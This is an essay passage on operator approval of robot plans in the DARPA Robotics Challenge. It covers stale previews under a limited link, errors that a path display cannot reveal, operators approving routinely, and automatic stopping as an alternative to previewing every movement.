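Executing a stored chunk exactly as the operator approved it can be dangerous if something has moved since the preview, because the plan is then stale. The software therefore needs to cancel the approval when the arm or the surroundings have changed too much.

The Robotics Challenge produced several examples of this problem. Boston Engineering (2022), which DARPA chose to lead a study of how operators worked with the robots, describes robots that went through the whole motion of grasping a valve while the valve was beside the hand. The software was using an old laser scan, or the robot had misjudged its position within that scan. The hand and the valve could still appear to line up on the operator's screen.

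The restricted connection made such mismatches more likely. One link carried about 9,600 bits a second throughout the course. A robot with 30 joints that sent each angle as a 16-bit number would need 480 bits for a complete set, which would take a twentieth of a second to send. A 100-kilobyte image would take about 83 seconds on the same link. The robot model on the screen could therefore be up to date while the surroundings shown with it were more than a minute old.

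Some teams dealt with this by showing two robot models, one in the current pose and one in the pose the robot had when the last image or scan arrived. The operator could see from the gap between them how far the robot had moved since then. The models don't show whether anything else has moved, and Boston Engineering notes that the technique works less well when the surroundings are changing too.

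If the connection fails completely, the robot's current pose is also unknown. The model on the screen can then show only the pose the operator commanded, which may differ from the robot's actual pose. Boston Engineering recommends showing the last confirmed pose alongside the commanded one, so that the operator doesn't assume the robot has carried out the command.

Old objects can also stay on the screen. Operators usually had to add and remove virtual objects themselves, so in one run a virtual valve was still displayed while the team worked on other tasks. The team found this frustrating but knew the course too well to be misled. In an unfamiliar building, an operator might believe the valve was really there.

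The software could save the camera images and arm position used for the preview and compare them with new readings just before the arm moves. If the mug has moved by more than a few centimetres, for instance, the software would cancel the approval and show a new plan. Setting an expiry time on the approval would not be enough on its own, because somebody reaching for the mug can change the scene in half a second.

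The comparison should continue once the robot starts moving. The WPI-CMU team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, mounted cameras at its Atlas robot's knees so that the operators could compare each planned footstep with the real one. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes a bad step on the rough terrain that left one foot resting on two different blocks. The operators noticed quickly, stopped the robot and worked out how to recover without a fall.

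### Errors that a path display cannot reveal

The preview may leave out the result the operator cares about, even when the robot executes the right plan in an unchanged scene. MIT's second run contained two examples, though neither was clearly a handback failure.

In the first, the robot picked up the drill, switched it on and started cutting the wall, but did not cut deeply enough. According to MIT's account, the drill bit slipped out during the cut. A preview of the arm's path would show the hand moving in the right circle, but not whether the bit would stay in the wall.

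The robot then fell while it was dropping the drill. Its planned movement turned the pelvis past 180 degrees, and the software started recording the angle as −180 degrees. The controller treated this change as a real jump and became unstable. Both numbers describe the same direction, so the robot model would look identical on the screen, and an operator could not have found the bug by inspecting the planned pose.

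A useful preview has to help the operator foresee the likely harm. For a walking robot, it might show how close the planned motion comes to making the robot lose its balance, and for a drill, the expected force against the wall. Some of these predictions require a physics simulation, which takes longer than drawing a path.

### Delay and routine approval

MIT's team could simulate walking plans before execution, but did not do so in the contest because ten seconds of walking would have taken more than 100 seconds to simulate. Finding arm movements that avoided all obstacles took 10 to 60 seconds, and the results were sometimes awkward. The team removed the automatic collision check and relied on the operator to spot collisions in the preview.

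This may have been reasonable for the contest, because collisions were rare in its arm tasks. In a kitchen, where people and objects move around, it would rely heavily on the operator's eyesight. Rosen and colleagues' experiment suggests she would do better with a headset than with MIT's flat screens, but it doesn't show that her judgement could replace an automatic check.

In a laboratory test of MIT's semi-automatic system, one operator turned a valve ten times with each of four versions of the interface. The version with the full task sequence was faster than manual control, even with the approvals, and its times varied less. The researchers did not compare it with an equally automatic version without approvals, so the test doesn't show how much time the approvals took.

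Inspecting plans was worthwhile for some teams. The WPI-CMU team found that its planning program was slow and often produced unusable arm movements, so an operator had to check each result carefully. The team later thought it should have prepared all the movements in advance and adjusted them to the target's position. This would have given the operator fewer new plans to inspect.

Results from the contest as a whole are harder to interpret. Boston Engineering found that, among teams with a lot of training, those that simulated movements before executing them were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks. In a separate comparison of teams with good operating techniques, those that used simulation completed more tasks but also had more incidents. Teams with good simulations may also have had better robots or more experienced programmers. The extra incidents might have happened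 because previews made operators too confident, or just because these teams attempted more difficult work.

Operators may also stop looking at previews before they approve them. In MIT's two runs, the robot executed 79 automatically generated plans, and the automatic sequence was interrupted only four times. Marion and colleagues attribute all four interruptions to unforeseen events that the operators detected, such as a foot clipping a block and a wrist motor overheating. Apparently, none of them happened because a plan looked wrong in the preview.

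The plans may simply have been good, in which case an operator who inspected every one would leave the same record as an operator who approved them all without looking. Researchers could tell the two apart by inserting a few faulty plans in a simulator and counting how many the operator accepts.

The contest suggests that operators may contribute more by checking the scene. On the terrain and the stairs, MIT's operators mostly made adjustments of about a centimetre to where the software had placed the blocks and steps. Asking the operator whether a virtual block matches the real one gives her something specific to compare, whereas asking her to approve a plan leaves her to decide what to look for.

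### Stopping the robot instead of previewing every movement

The Florida-based team IHMC, which also used an Atlas robot, relied less on previews. Its software measured how close the robot was to losing its balance while its arms were working. When the balance error reached about 2 centimetres, the operator heard beeps, which became more frequent as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms and reset the queue of planned actions.

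IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that this greatly reduced how much attention the operator needed. She no longer had to preview each movement and check three times for collisions, because the robot would stop if it pushed too hard against something. IHMC also thought its robot walked faster and fell less often once the operators became less cautious. The team had the second-best result on the second day, although that doesn't show how much the alarm contributed.

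Automatic stopping has the advantage of responding to what actually happens. For example, when the WPI-CMU robot's right forearm failed during the drill task, the arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. No preview of the planned cut would have shown this. The team's software detected that the robot was close to falling, cancelled the arm movements and kept the robot balanced until the operator could recover it.

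But a stop helps only if the robot can detect the problem before causing serious harm. If the robot pushes against a wall, its sensors can measure the force as it builds. But they may not detect that it is about to pour coffee into the wrong cup, and stopping after the first splash is too late. An operator could catch that mistake before the robot pours if the preview showed which cup it had chosen.

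Atkeson and colleagues concluded that interfaces should show as little information as possible, and suggested that the best one might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button". A detailed preview before every movement would go against this advice. A preview shown only at handbacks would interrupt the operator less often, and it would appear when her expectations are most likely to differ from the robot's plan.

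Each automatic stop also leads to another handback once the operator has dealt with the problem. Both IHMC's and WPI-CMU's software cleared the interrupted movements when stopping the robot, so leftover commands could not push it against the same wall again.
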